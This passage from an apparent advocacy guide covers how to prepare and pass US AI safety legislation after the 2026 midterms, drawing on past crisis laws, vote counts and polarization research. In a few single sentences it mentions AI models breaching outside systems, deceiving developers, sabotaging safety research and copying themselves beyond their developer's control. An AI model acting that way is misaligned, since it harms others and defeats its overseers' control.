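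Something similar happens between governments. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a March report for the London think tank Chatham House, compared three global crises and concluded that crises speed up existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. The 2008 financial crisis mainly strengthened central banks, finance ministries and the G20, all of which already existed. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked files in British hospitals. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and domestic reforms followed. Little changed internationally, because no institution had the jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. Covid-19 did far more harm than either crisis but still produced few lasting international mechanisms, which the report attributes to the dispute over the virus's origins, the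 politics around experts and the weakness of the World Health Organization.

### Three crisis laws

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm gives three American examples of laws that drew on earlier proposals. All three examples are fairly sound, though each case was more complicated than the short version suggests.

The best documented example of a proposal prepared in advance is the bank rescue of 2008. That April, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and two advisers, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, brought the chairman of the Federal Reserve a plan for a total collapse of the financial system. They called it "Break the Glass", like a fire alarm, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft bill requesting $700 billion to buy assets that banks could not sell (Swagel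 2009).

gabsherm dates the three-page proposal to months before the crisis, which seems to merge two documents. The ideas were in the April plan, but the Treasury sent Congress the bill itself on 20 September, five days after Lehman's bankruptcy. Even the April plan came after the failure of another investment bank, Bear Stearns, so the officials prepared between two shocks and not before the first.

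The short draft determined what was negotiated but not the outcome. It would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House rejected a revised bill on 29 September, and the version that became law on 3 October added oversight bodies and released the money in stages. The act also allowed the Treasury to buy securities directly from banks (Baily and Litan, 2008). Within two weeks Paulson announced that he would buy bank shares, and in November he dropped the plan to buy the unsaleable assets. The law was still useful because its text allowed more than the original plan required.

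A less famous proposal from the same Treasury survived a change of party. According to Swagel, Treasury staff under George W. Bush developed the idea in October 2007, and the Obama administration refined it for the programme against foreclosures that began in March 2009.

The second law concerns cyberattacks. Congress had created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and four sitting legislators served on it. In March 2020 the commission published more than 80 recommendations, including a national law on reporting cyber incidents. Nine months later the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders had broken into federal agencies' systems through a routine software update. gabsherm credits the commission with shaping the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, and reports that the government carried out roughly 80 percent of the recommendations over the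 following five years.

But the act passed fifteen months after the news of SolarWinds, as part of a large spending bill. In between, a ransomware attack shut down a major fuel pipeline, and Congress left the proposal out of its annual defence bill. After the act passed, the agency in charge missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rules companies would have to follow. The prepared recommendation saved Congress some work, but people still had to keep promoting it through several failures.

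The PATRIOT Act became law much faster, with President Bush signing it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. According to gabsherm, the core of the Act was surveillance proposals that had previously lacked enough political will to pass. The Justice Department had sought some of these powers for years, including clearer authority to collect records of internet communications.

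These examples all ended in a law, so they can't show how often a prepared proposal fails. President Biden's 2021 pandemic plan was ready during a pandemic, and Congress still left most of it unfunded. A prepared proposal probably helps a great deal, but only if a majority already wants to act.

All three laws also came from inside government, as gabsherm notes. Treasury officials could hand over a draft and then defend it in the negotiations, which an advocate usually can't attend. Her best substitute is a staff member who has read her proposal and can explain it when she isn't there. She can also give evidence to a commission like Solarium, whose members can take the result into Congress. She will probably lose control of the text, and perhaps the credit. She will also compete with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI, by gabsherm's count, and several official bodies that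 connected outside experts with the government have closed or gone dormant.

### What to have ready

Whittlestone suggests that advocates write blueprints for regulation that has no chance of passing today but might pass after an incident or a change of government. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment as an international precedent. American officials had led the drafting of a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before enough countries agreed to it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend a draft with a fixed core, separate parts that negotiators can add or remove, and enforcement through existing institutions.

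For an American law on AI, the preparation could go in this order:

1. Write a one-page problem statement. It should explain what could happen and which gap in current law allows it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes one such gap. A company is liable when an employee harms somebody in the course of business, but probably not when an AI agent that it uses internally does the same. A legislator can understand this without knowing how the agent works.
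2. Turn it into a short draft text of two or three pages. This should name the companies it covers, their duties, the agency that would enforce them, the cost and the date of the first review. An existing agency is better than a new one, which could take a year to hire staff.
3. Prepare a smaller and a larger version with the same definitions, so that negotiators can move from one to the other. The smaller version might require companies to report serious incidents and protect employees who report dangers. In the larger one, the government could also stop the training or release of a model that fails independent tests.
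4. Find named staff to read it before any crisis, in the committees that would handle the bill and in the agency that would enforce it. Record each person's objections and revise the text. Two readers in each office are safer than one, because staff often leave after an election.
5. List the triggering events, and write beside each one which version to propose and whom to call. An AI-assisted attack that closes hospitals might justify the larger version, while a near miss inside a company might support only the smaller. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend exercises in which officials rehearse such events, and advocates could join them or run their own.
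6. Set a schedule for updating all this, perhaps twice a year and after every election. New models may make the technical definitions obsolete, and half the telephone numbers may be wrong.

The larger version needs as much care as the smaller one, although it is less likely to be adopted today. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, expects a severe incident to change the debate in three ways. The public might want to obstruct AI companies, which current proposals try hard to avoid. Most of the legislators would know little about AI. They would also have to explain their law to voters in one simple message, which he guesses will be "ban superintelligence". If so, somebody should already have worked out what such a ban would prohibit and how inspectors would detect violations.

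### Votes in the Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, but Donald Trump remains president until January 2029. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise block them by refusing to end debate (the filibuster). To override a presidential veto, Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes.

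Early counts of Democratic seats were too low. On 4 November, National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* gave Democrats at least 54 senators and more than 250 representatives. Results in Alaska and Mississippi later raised the Senate figure to 56, including two senators who vote with the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). Alaska certified its result on 23 November. The House count is 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans (Commander, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, 2026). That count was not quite final on 5 December, because Minnesota was due to certify a recount on 8 December and two Louisiana seats were due to go to run-offs on 12 December (Los Angeles Times, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount*, 2026).

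If every Democrat votes for a bill, the number of Republicans it needs is the threshold minus the Democratic seats:

- To end debate in the Senate: 60 − 56 = 4
- To override a veto in the Senate: 67 − 56 = 11
- To override a veto in the House: 290 − 260 = 30, or 28 if Democrats win both run-offs

Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one. An advocate who had assumed 250 Democratic seats in the House would have thought she needed 40 Republicans there instead of 30. An override is harder in the Senate, where it needs 11 of the 44 Republicans, or a quarter, than in the House, where it needs about a sixth of them.

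| Route | Republican votes needed | What to have ready |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone bill that the president signs | 4 senators | The smaller version |
| Stand-alone bill over a veto | 11 senators and 28 to 30 representatives | The larger version, for use after a shock |
| Provision in a must-pass bill | The same votes, but a veto would also block the rest of the bill | A paragraph of text or a line in a budget |
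| Congressional hearing | None, if the committee's majority agrees | Questions, witnesses and a list of documents |
| State law | None in Congress | A draft that fits the state's existing law |

A stand-alone bill could plausibly reach 60 votes in the Senate. Wiblin names three Republican senators who have led calls for action on AI, and thinks that measures against the theft of AI models by China might get 70 votes or more. He is less sure about incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Strong rules on AI development would be harder to enact. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trump told an interviewer before the election, "I'll become Mr. Veto", but added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point. Wiblin fears that a bill mild enough to win 67 senators, the number needed to override a veto, would do little.

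Must-pass bills include the defence bill and the 12 annual bills that fund the government. Of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, Congress overrode only the one on the defence bill, in January 2021. Wiblin suggests using a must-pass bill to fund the federal office that tests AI models. Opponents can use these bills too. In autumn 2025, supporters of federal preemption, which would override state laws on AI, tried and failed to add it to the defence bill. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, thinks a single influential legislator can block a last-minute addition, which is another reason to show the text to staff early.

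Hearings don't need Republican votes or the president's consent, so they will probably come first. The National Law Review expects them from early 2027, and reports that House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours. An advocate can help by supplying precise questions. Wiblin would ask companies under oath which models they are training, with how much computing power, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. The answers could also improve the advocate's problem statement. The Senate can question nominees in the same way and reject them, but Wiblin considers this the least important route.

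The Democratic majority also protects state laws, because most of the party's proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. The National Law Review therefore predicts that California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will keep setting the standard companies must meet. An advocate with a stalled federal draft could offer a version of it to one of these states.

### When the window might close

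Leicht predicted early in 2026 that a window would open once the new Congress met and would start to close less than a year later, around late 2027, as candidates prepared for the presidential primaries. A politician who wants to campaign on AI has less reason to settle the issue beforehand. He also expected majorities so thin that a few defectors could block any law, but the Democratic majorities turned out much larger. He thought Trump would sign a law that both parties supported, because a veto could hurt Vice President JD Vance's chances in 2028, and the forecast depends heavily on that guess.

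The National Law Review similarly expects attention to move quickly to the 2028 election, and doubts that Congress will pass a comprehensive law without a major incident. Wiblin expects the days and weeks after the next such shock to matter more than any date on the political calendar, though nobody can predict when it will come. An advocate can prepare for both the calendar and a shock by finishing the smaller version of a proposal before January 2027 and keeping the larger one up to date.

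OpenAI wants Congress to act sooner, before it adjourns. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's head of global affairs wrote on 9 September that the window was open "for now". His proposals would place real duties on his own company. He asked for mandatory federal safety rules, independent assessment and incident reporting, and endorsed four Californian bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support.

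OpenAI also has an interest in when a law passes and what it says. A Republican-controlled Congress would write any law passed before adjournment, and Leicht had already observed that Democrats could probably get better terms by waiting. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only a handful of leading laboratories and to leave openly published models largely alone. He hoped that states would adopt similar safeguards for Congress to turn into national law, which would spare OpenAI from following many different sets of rules. He wrote a day after Coxon's resignation and weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when the company had good reason to appear cooperative. His claim may still be true, but advocates shouldn't accept a weaker law just to meet a company's timetable.

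### Outdated drafts, weak laws and misused powers

People write proposals with the last crisis in mind. Lehane asks that companies notify anyone whose security their models breach if the models then access, alter or destroy that party's systems or confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face incident almost exactly, but it would not cover a model that deceives its own developers or quietly sabotages their safety research. He also supports reports on other serious incidents, but leaves the hard part, defining them, for later. The bank rescue avoided this problem because the people who drafted it had allowed for more than one remedy.

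Flexible definitions are one way to allow for surprises. *Radical Optionality*, by the AI law writers Winter and Bullock, recommends definitions that regulators can update faster than Congress can amend a statute. But this flexibility also gives more discretion to officials, including those a bill's drafters would never trust.

A weak law can do harm by making the subject seem settled, as the 1963 test ban did for nuclear testing. Leicht warns of a bargain in which Congress broadly overrides state laws and in return passes narrow rules about whatever harms are in the news. Such a law could leave less protection than before. He also warns that advocates who praise every AI law will get a reputation for wanting regulation of any kind. Advocates should decide in advance which terms would make them oppose a bill, and share those terms with the staff who have read their draft. The terms should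 probably include a ban on stricter state laws, unless the federal rules are strong.

Leicht recommends building serious safety measures into the popular parts of a bill, since negotiators can easily drop a separate chapter on frontier AI. In a child safety law, for example, advocates could propose testing the model itself for deception and flattery, instead of a rule that only requires age checks. The same tests might also detect more dangerous behaviour.

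The PATRIOT Act shows that a power can be used well beyond its original purpose. One section let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006 the government used it to collect millions of Americans' phone records in bulk, which the public learned only in 2013. Jim Sensenbrenner, the Republican who had introduced the act in the House, objected that Congress had never intended this. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the section did not permit bulk collection, and Congress ended the programme. Expiry dates had given little protection. Several of the act's surveillance powers were due to lapse at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006.

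A power to shut down AI models could also be misused. The Cato Institute fears that a president would use it against companies whose models produce content he dislikes, and cites the administration's recent treatment of Anthropic. It wants a named agency, a clear threshold, and a judge's approval before any shutdown, with the burden of proof on the government. It approves of the threshold in a bill Anthropic drafted, which covers risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Wilkinson and colleagues, who want governments to have more emergency powers, also ask for defined triggers, judicial limits and transparency.

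The Cato Institute generally opposes heavy regulation and supports federal preemption, but these safeguards are sensible regardless of one's views on either. They suit ordinary accidents better than loss of control, because an AI system that has escaped may not have hurt anybody yet. The judge would then have to rule on a prediction, perhaps within hours. A draft could help by listing events that count as evidence of the risk, such as a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control, and by providing for a judge on call. The safeguards are worth some delay because a president whom the reader distrusts could one day hold this power.

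### The case for small gains now

Waiting for a better window delays preparation, and government offices take years to build. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should now collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, set security standards and learn to test models, without yet imposing heavy rules. They think the burden on companies would be negligible and taxpayers would bear most of the cost. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could support this, because a government that understands the technology is also less likely to overreact.

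This fits the evidence from past crises. If crises mainly strengthen institutions that already exist, a small testing office helps prepare for a larger law. Britain, for example, already had its cyber security centre when WannaCry struck. Small bills also give advocates practice and introduce them to the staff they will need later. Partly for this reason, Wiblin wants some people to work on today's policy while others draft for the next shock. Whittlestone likewise thinks different organisations should follow her three paths at the same time.

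Small gains may fall far short of what is needed. Wiblin believes that the world needs to slow AI development while models are near human level, and that companies might fully automate AI research as early as 2027. Incident reports and a bigger testing budget would not slow development by themselves. But they would do little to weaken a campaign for stronger rules, provided the bill leaves states free to go further and advocates still ask for the larger version on the day the smaller one passes.

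## Winning and keeping allies in more than one party

A finished draft still needs legislators to sponsor it, and if they all belong to one party, an election can stop it. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, began work on a framework for AI legislation with another Democrat and two Republicans. In November 2024 the Republicans won the presidency and the Senate. Three days after the election, Transformer relayed a Politico report that the framework was "likely dead". Having two Republican partners had not been enough to save a plan so closely identified with Schumer. Transformer also expected Donald Trump to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which he did.

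New officials may also reject a proposal because of who supported it before. Leicht writes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that in 2023 advocates could talk about national security to a conservative and about powerful technology companies to a liberal, since neither had heard much about AI safety. Later, AI safety had a reputation as a Biden-era form of regulation. Republicans' first reaction was to ask whether a proposal was what the other side had wanted the year before, and better wording did little to help. Changing such a reputation takes much longer than replacing lost contacts, which an advocate can do in a few months.

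### How climate change became a party issue

Before the negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, Republican and Democratic voters held similar beliefs about climate change. In Gallup polls, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about it grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

One explanation is that voters took cues from politicians' statements about where their parties stood. People may follow their own party's leaders or react against the other party's. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annual from 1986. They used automated text analysis to track what politicians of each party said in the news. Scepticism among Republicans was strongly associated with messages from Democratic politicians, and the messages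 appeared to come before the scepticism. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more sceptical.

*How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, by the same researchers for the Breakthrough Institute, reports that at least 90 percent of Democratic messages since the 1990s had supported climate science or climate action. Under George W. Bush, fewer than 20 percent of Republican messages cast doubt on the science, but in Obama's second term over 40 percent opposed either the science or climate policy. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, appeared in more than half of Fox News stories about climate change in 2007, the year after he released his film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and about 75 percent of Republicans disliked him.

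Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a party dispute, conservatives who followed politics were more likely than liberals to believe climate scientists. Later, conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but no more likely to doubt evolution. A general distrust of science would not explain that difference.

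These studies probably overstate the effect of Democrats speaking up. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that members' attention to climate change followed news stories and outside events, which could also have affected voters directly. Merkley and Stecula recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the sample may not represent Republicans in general. They also play down organised climate denial because it appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles, but they concede that it may have influenced voters through Republican politicians.

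Politicians can also be more divided than the people who elect them. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* compared the two groups in eight countries and found that right-leaning politicians believed less in human-caused warming than right-leaning citizens did. An advocate who relies on voter polls may therefore overestimate her support in a legislature.

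It is better to have leaders of several parties speak at about the same time than to ask friendly politicians to keep quiet. Their silence would avoid the backlash, but an issue rarely becomes important without politicians' help. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* reports that at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Canadian politicians of all parties took the disease seriously and the public did not split along party lines. Tesler's experiment suggests that Americans would doubt climate change less if more Republicans in Congress accepted it.

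### Four levels of official support

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, sorts policymakers into four levels. The last column of the table lists suggested requests for moving an official up one level or keeping a champion.

| Level | Where the official stands | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: aware | Knows that serious people think there is a big problem | A second meeting, with an expert the official's own party respects |
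| 1: convinced | Believes that AI poses an existential risk | A question at a hearing or a letter to a company |
| 2: engaged | Actively works for safety measures | A bill with a partner from another party |
| 3: champion | Keeps pushing when it is costly or lonely | Help in recruiting a colleague who could take over |

CeSIA's head estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he met at international forums had not reached level 0, and that his typical meeting with a senior policymaker starts from that point. He counted 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, but only about three champions. A slightly earlier count had 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, a more even split than in the Congress that will meet in January. These are one advocate's judgements, and he has an interest in showing that more advocacy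 is needed.

Staff usually hear the warning before the politician does, and they have little time for it. One advocate who lobbied Congress estimated that an aide has one hour a year for each AI proposal, or 20 to 30 minutes after interruptions. The estimate assumes that the aide works 3,000 hours a year and divides them evenly among six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for technology. If those are divided among 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, which the estimate divides among 25 proposals. The figure is for a single proposal, though people sometimes repeat it as the time an aide spends on AI altogether. The inputs are guesses, and AI probably takes up more of an aide's year now, but she is still unlikely to read a 50-page report.

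One meeting will rarely be enough to win an ally. CeSIA's head cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and he recommends having several people make the same case independently. Companies already meet officials far more often than civil society groups or academics do. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

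Committee staff deserve particular attention because they write and amend bills for many members. Civil servants matter because most of them stay when ministers leave. They draft the rules, answer a new minister's first questions and decide which old files to show her. *The invisible side of AI governance* argues that AI safety advocates neglect work with staff and officials compared with open letters and press coverage. The effect of this work is also harder to check, because officials seldom say in public who changed their minds. In the United States, Trump moved in 2025 to make many policy officials easier to dismiss, so an advocate there should not depend on one sympathetic civil servant.

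An advocate who wants sponsors from both parties should find the second before the first announces the bill. The second sponsor can then help write the bill and claim it as her own, instead of joining a rival's project later. The best partner is someone whose own party trusts them on the subject, such as a defence specialist, and not simply the member who most often votes with the other side.

The handover begins the day after an election. In the US House, the majority party normally controls about two thirds of each committee's staff budget, so many experienced aides lose their jobs when control changes. Before they leave, an advocate can ask them who will take over the issue and request an introduction. She can then give the successor a page on what the office has done, which objections remain and who in the other party has helped. She should also keep in touch with members of the party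 that lost. Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, for example, will lose the chair of the House Homeland Security Committee in January 2027 but remain in Congress. According to MeriTalk, he wants the parties to work together on AI and cybersecurity.

### Nunn-Lugar

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised the question of who would control nearly 30,000 Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. At Harvard, the physicist Ashton Carter and three colleagues studied the danger with money from the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation. Their report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, appeared that November.

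Congress had just turned against a related proposal. Sam Nunn and Les Aspin, the Democrats who chaired the Senate and House Armed Services Committees, wanted to use up to $1 billion of the defence budget for aid to the Soviet Union, much of it humanitarian. The United States was recovering from a recession, foreign aid was unpopular, and they withdrew the plan in mid-November.

On 19 November Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and other specialists to Nunn's office. Richard Lugar, a senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, joined them. Carter stayed afterwards to work on a text with aides to both senators. Two days later he briefed a breakfast meeting of senators from both parties, and on 25 November the Senate approved the plan by 86 votes to 8. President George H. W. Bush, whose administration had shown little enthusiasm, signed it on 12 December. The law let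 the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons.

Unlike the failed plan, the new one had a Republican sponsor and concentrated on weapons. Nobody can say which difference mattered more. The speed is also a little misleading, because Carnegie had spent years funding seminars where members of Congress met Soviet specialists, so the senators already knew the subject and some of the people.

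The programme then needed money every year. Under President Clinton, several people who had designed it went to the Pentagon to run it. Aspin became defence secretary and Carter became an assistant secretary. William Perry, who had been at the meeting in Nunn's office, succeeded Aspin. In 1996 another Republican, Pete Domenici, joined Nunn and Lugar to expand the work, shortly before Nunn retired. George W. Bush's administration reviewed the programme in 2001 and considered cuts, but kept it, and Congress later allowed it to operate outside the former Soviet Union. Under Obama it helped destroy Syria's chemical weapons. Russia ended most of its participation by 2015, but the programme continued in other countries.

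By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up the nuclear weapons on their territory. By 2013 the Nunn-Lugar programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads, though arms treaties would have removed some of them anyway. Advocates of reducing existential risk can point to few better results. Advocates of reducing AI risk have a harder task, because Nunn and Lugar faced no rich industry that stood to lose, and American contractors earned money from the work. Working with the other party can also hurt a politician. Lugar lost the Republican primary in 2012 to a challenger who attacked his willingness to work with Democrats.

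### Members of Parliament in Britain

The campaign group ControlAI has tried simply asking legislators for support. Alfour (2026), who originated the plan, explains it in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*. He thinks that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, and that other organisations act as if the problem were persuading them and worry too much about looking respectable.

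From late 2024, ControlAI's staff contacted members of both houses of Parliament, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to support binding rules on the most powerful AI. By December 2025, more than 100 had given their support, including Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. This is good evidence that plain talk about extinction does not put off every mainstream politician, and that a small group can reach several parties at once.

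The signatures on the statement are weaker evidence of influence on the government, because signing takes little effort and many of the supporters sit in the House of Lords, so they do not stand for election. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies with the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. In Canada, a single ControlAI employee assembled a group of MPs from several parties, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

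### American AI politics from 2023 to 2026

Some Republicans supported strict AI rules from the beginning. In September 2023 Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring developers of advanced models to have a licence. They kept working together after Trump returned to office, and in September 2025 they introduced a bill to require federal testing of advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Hawley did this while his own party's administration was opposing regulation, so he meets the definition of a champion. He has also sponsored a bill on developers' liability.

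Republicans also helped stop their party's leaders from overriding state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against a compromise on the provision, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Wiblin lists her with Hawley and John Kennedy of Louisiana as leaders of the push for action on AI.

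A cross-party bill can still divide advocates. In 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, presented a draft bill of nearly 300 pages. Leicht reports in *The Flood* that it would have put the most ambitious state rules into federal law and strengthened the federal office that tests models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with images of a vigil for dead children.

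Leicht liked the draft but doubts it would have passed. He worries that other politicians will conclude that any compromise on safety will bring attack ads against them. The groups had a serious reason to oppose the bill, because Congress might weaken the federal rules once the state laws were gone. They could have made that case without attacking the sponsor personally. Advocates will need more people like Trahan willing to negotiate with Republicans.

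By November 2026 the best-known Democratic and Republican voices on AI were far apart. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wanted her party to begin the new Congress with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus agreed. Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". MeriTalk reports that his administration uses that term for AI in general, so he may not have meant machines that surpass humans at everything, but voters will take it as an endorsement of superintelligence either way. If the climate research is right, cues like these could divide voters who now agree. Wiblin cites a poll in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development.

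### What the 2026 votes were about

In NBC's exit poll, 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. NBC asked about the two subjects together, and asked how much they mattered rather than what voters wanted done, so the figures don't measure support for AI safety. A Republican who wanted more data centres to beat China could have given the same answer as a Democrat who feared extinction.

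The gap of 26 points is still a warning sign. Earlier surveys found that members of both parties saw risks in AI about equally often, so they seem to differ in how much weight they give those risks. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with AI, because voters who are angry with the government may call many issues major. Comparing it with the gaps on other issues in the same poll would help to show how much is specific to AI.

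In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23 percent of voters across both parties called the subject crucial and 33 percent called it major, for a total of 56 percent. But more people cited corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. CBS News (2026) interpreted its exit poll as showing that the election was a referendum on Trump and that the economy hurt his party.

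Votes on data centres were much more one-sided. The Center for AI Safety found that voters chose restrictions or rejected a project on 44 of 45 local and state ballot questions. Another count puts it at 40 of 41. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some were bans while others only changed zoning or required approval. The totals therefore overstate how widely American voters considered the issue.

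Few people seem to oppose data centres because they fear extinction. Researchers who surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2026 found that 65 percent opposed data centres in their community (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, Talking Points Memo, 2026). Asked to explain why in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and that group would include people worried about jobs or privacy.

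Restrictions on data centres might slow AI a little, but the Center for AI Safety expects companies to build elsewhere and make their models more efficient. A legislator who has promised to block a local data centre has therefore not committed to anything on loss of control. An advocate can thank her for the promise and then ask about loss of control.

The survey shows that Republicans are open to restrictions. Fifty-two percent of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 76 percent of Democrats. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed one and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott said the state would stop issuing permits for data centres, but he lost. The whole Republican ticket lost there, so his defeat is weak evidence of whether the change of position helped him.

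### What campaign money bought

Two networks spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
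| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected at the time of the report | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races undecided |

Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate is not a sign of greater influence. Some of those it supported did not share its aims. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and had publicly supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. It also spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina, normally a safe state for the party.

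Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the most ambitious state AI laws. Both know how to draft such laws and what objections companies will raise, which may matter more than a few extra votes. MeriTalk reports that Rutinel wants incident reporting, independent reviews before major releases and protection for whistleblowers. But nobody knows how many of the ten winners would have lost without Public First's money.

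The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent $15 million for Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. The victory then cost Leading the Future support from donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million gift after protests from the company's employees, and the network's only named Democratic donor later said he would give no more. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) adds that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

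Large donations can attract press attention, and a cause that depends on one donor can be damaged by what that donor later does. Advocates had an earlier warning of both risks. In 2022 a committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress in Oregon who wanted to prevent pandemics. Much of the coverage was about the money, and Flynn lost his primary badly. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

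Public First has a similar weakness. According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Anthropic gave it $40 million in 2026. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation, but it also sells AI, so opponents can present the campaign as one company's attempt to write rules for its rivals.

The money was not especially partisan. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First, and its candidates included Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed testing AI for nuclear risks. Leading the Future has one affiliate for each party. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, published days before the election, finding that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Most of the conflict was within parties. Trump's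 statements and the Democrats' campaigns against data centres probably did more than this spending to divide voters.

Money can still drive away potential allies. Leicht reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members to avoid taking positions on AI, because any election that attracts AI money becomes a fight about AI. He expects employees of AI companies to donate much more once they can sell their shares, and wants them to fund many separate organisations. A national security group could then approach conservatives without being linked to a group that works with trade unions. Small groups with different demands may be easier to ignore, but they could reduce that problem by agreeing on one or two measures, such as independent testing, and arguing for them separately.

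After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman told supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition, since they will need 60 votes in the Senate. The advice is sound, even though his employers benefit from the 60-vote requirement.

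## Working with scientists and journalists

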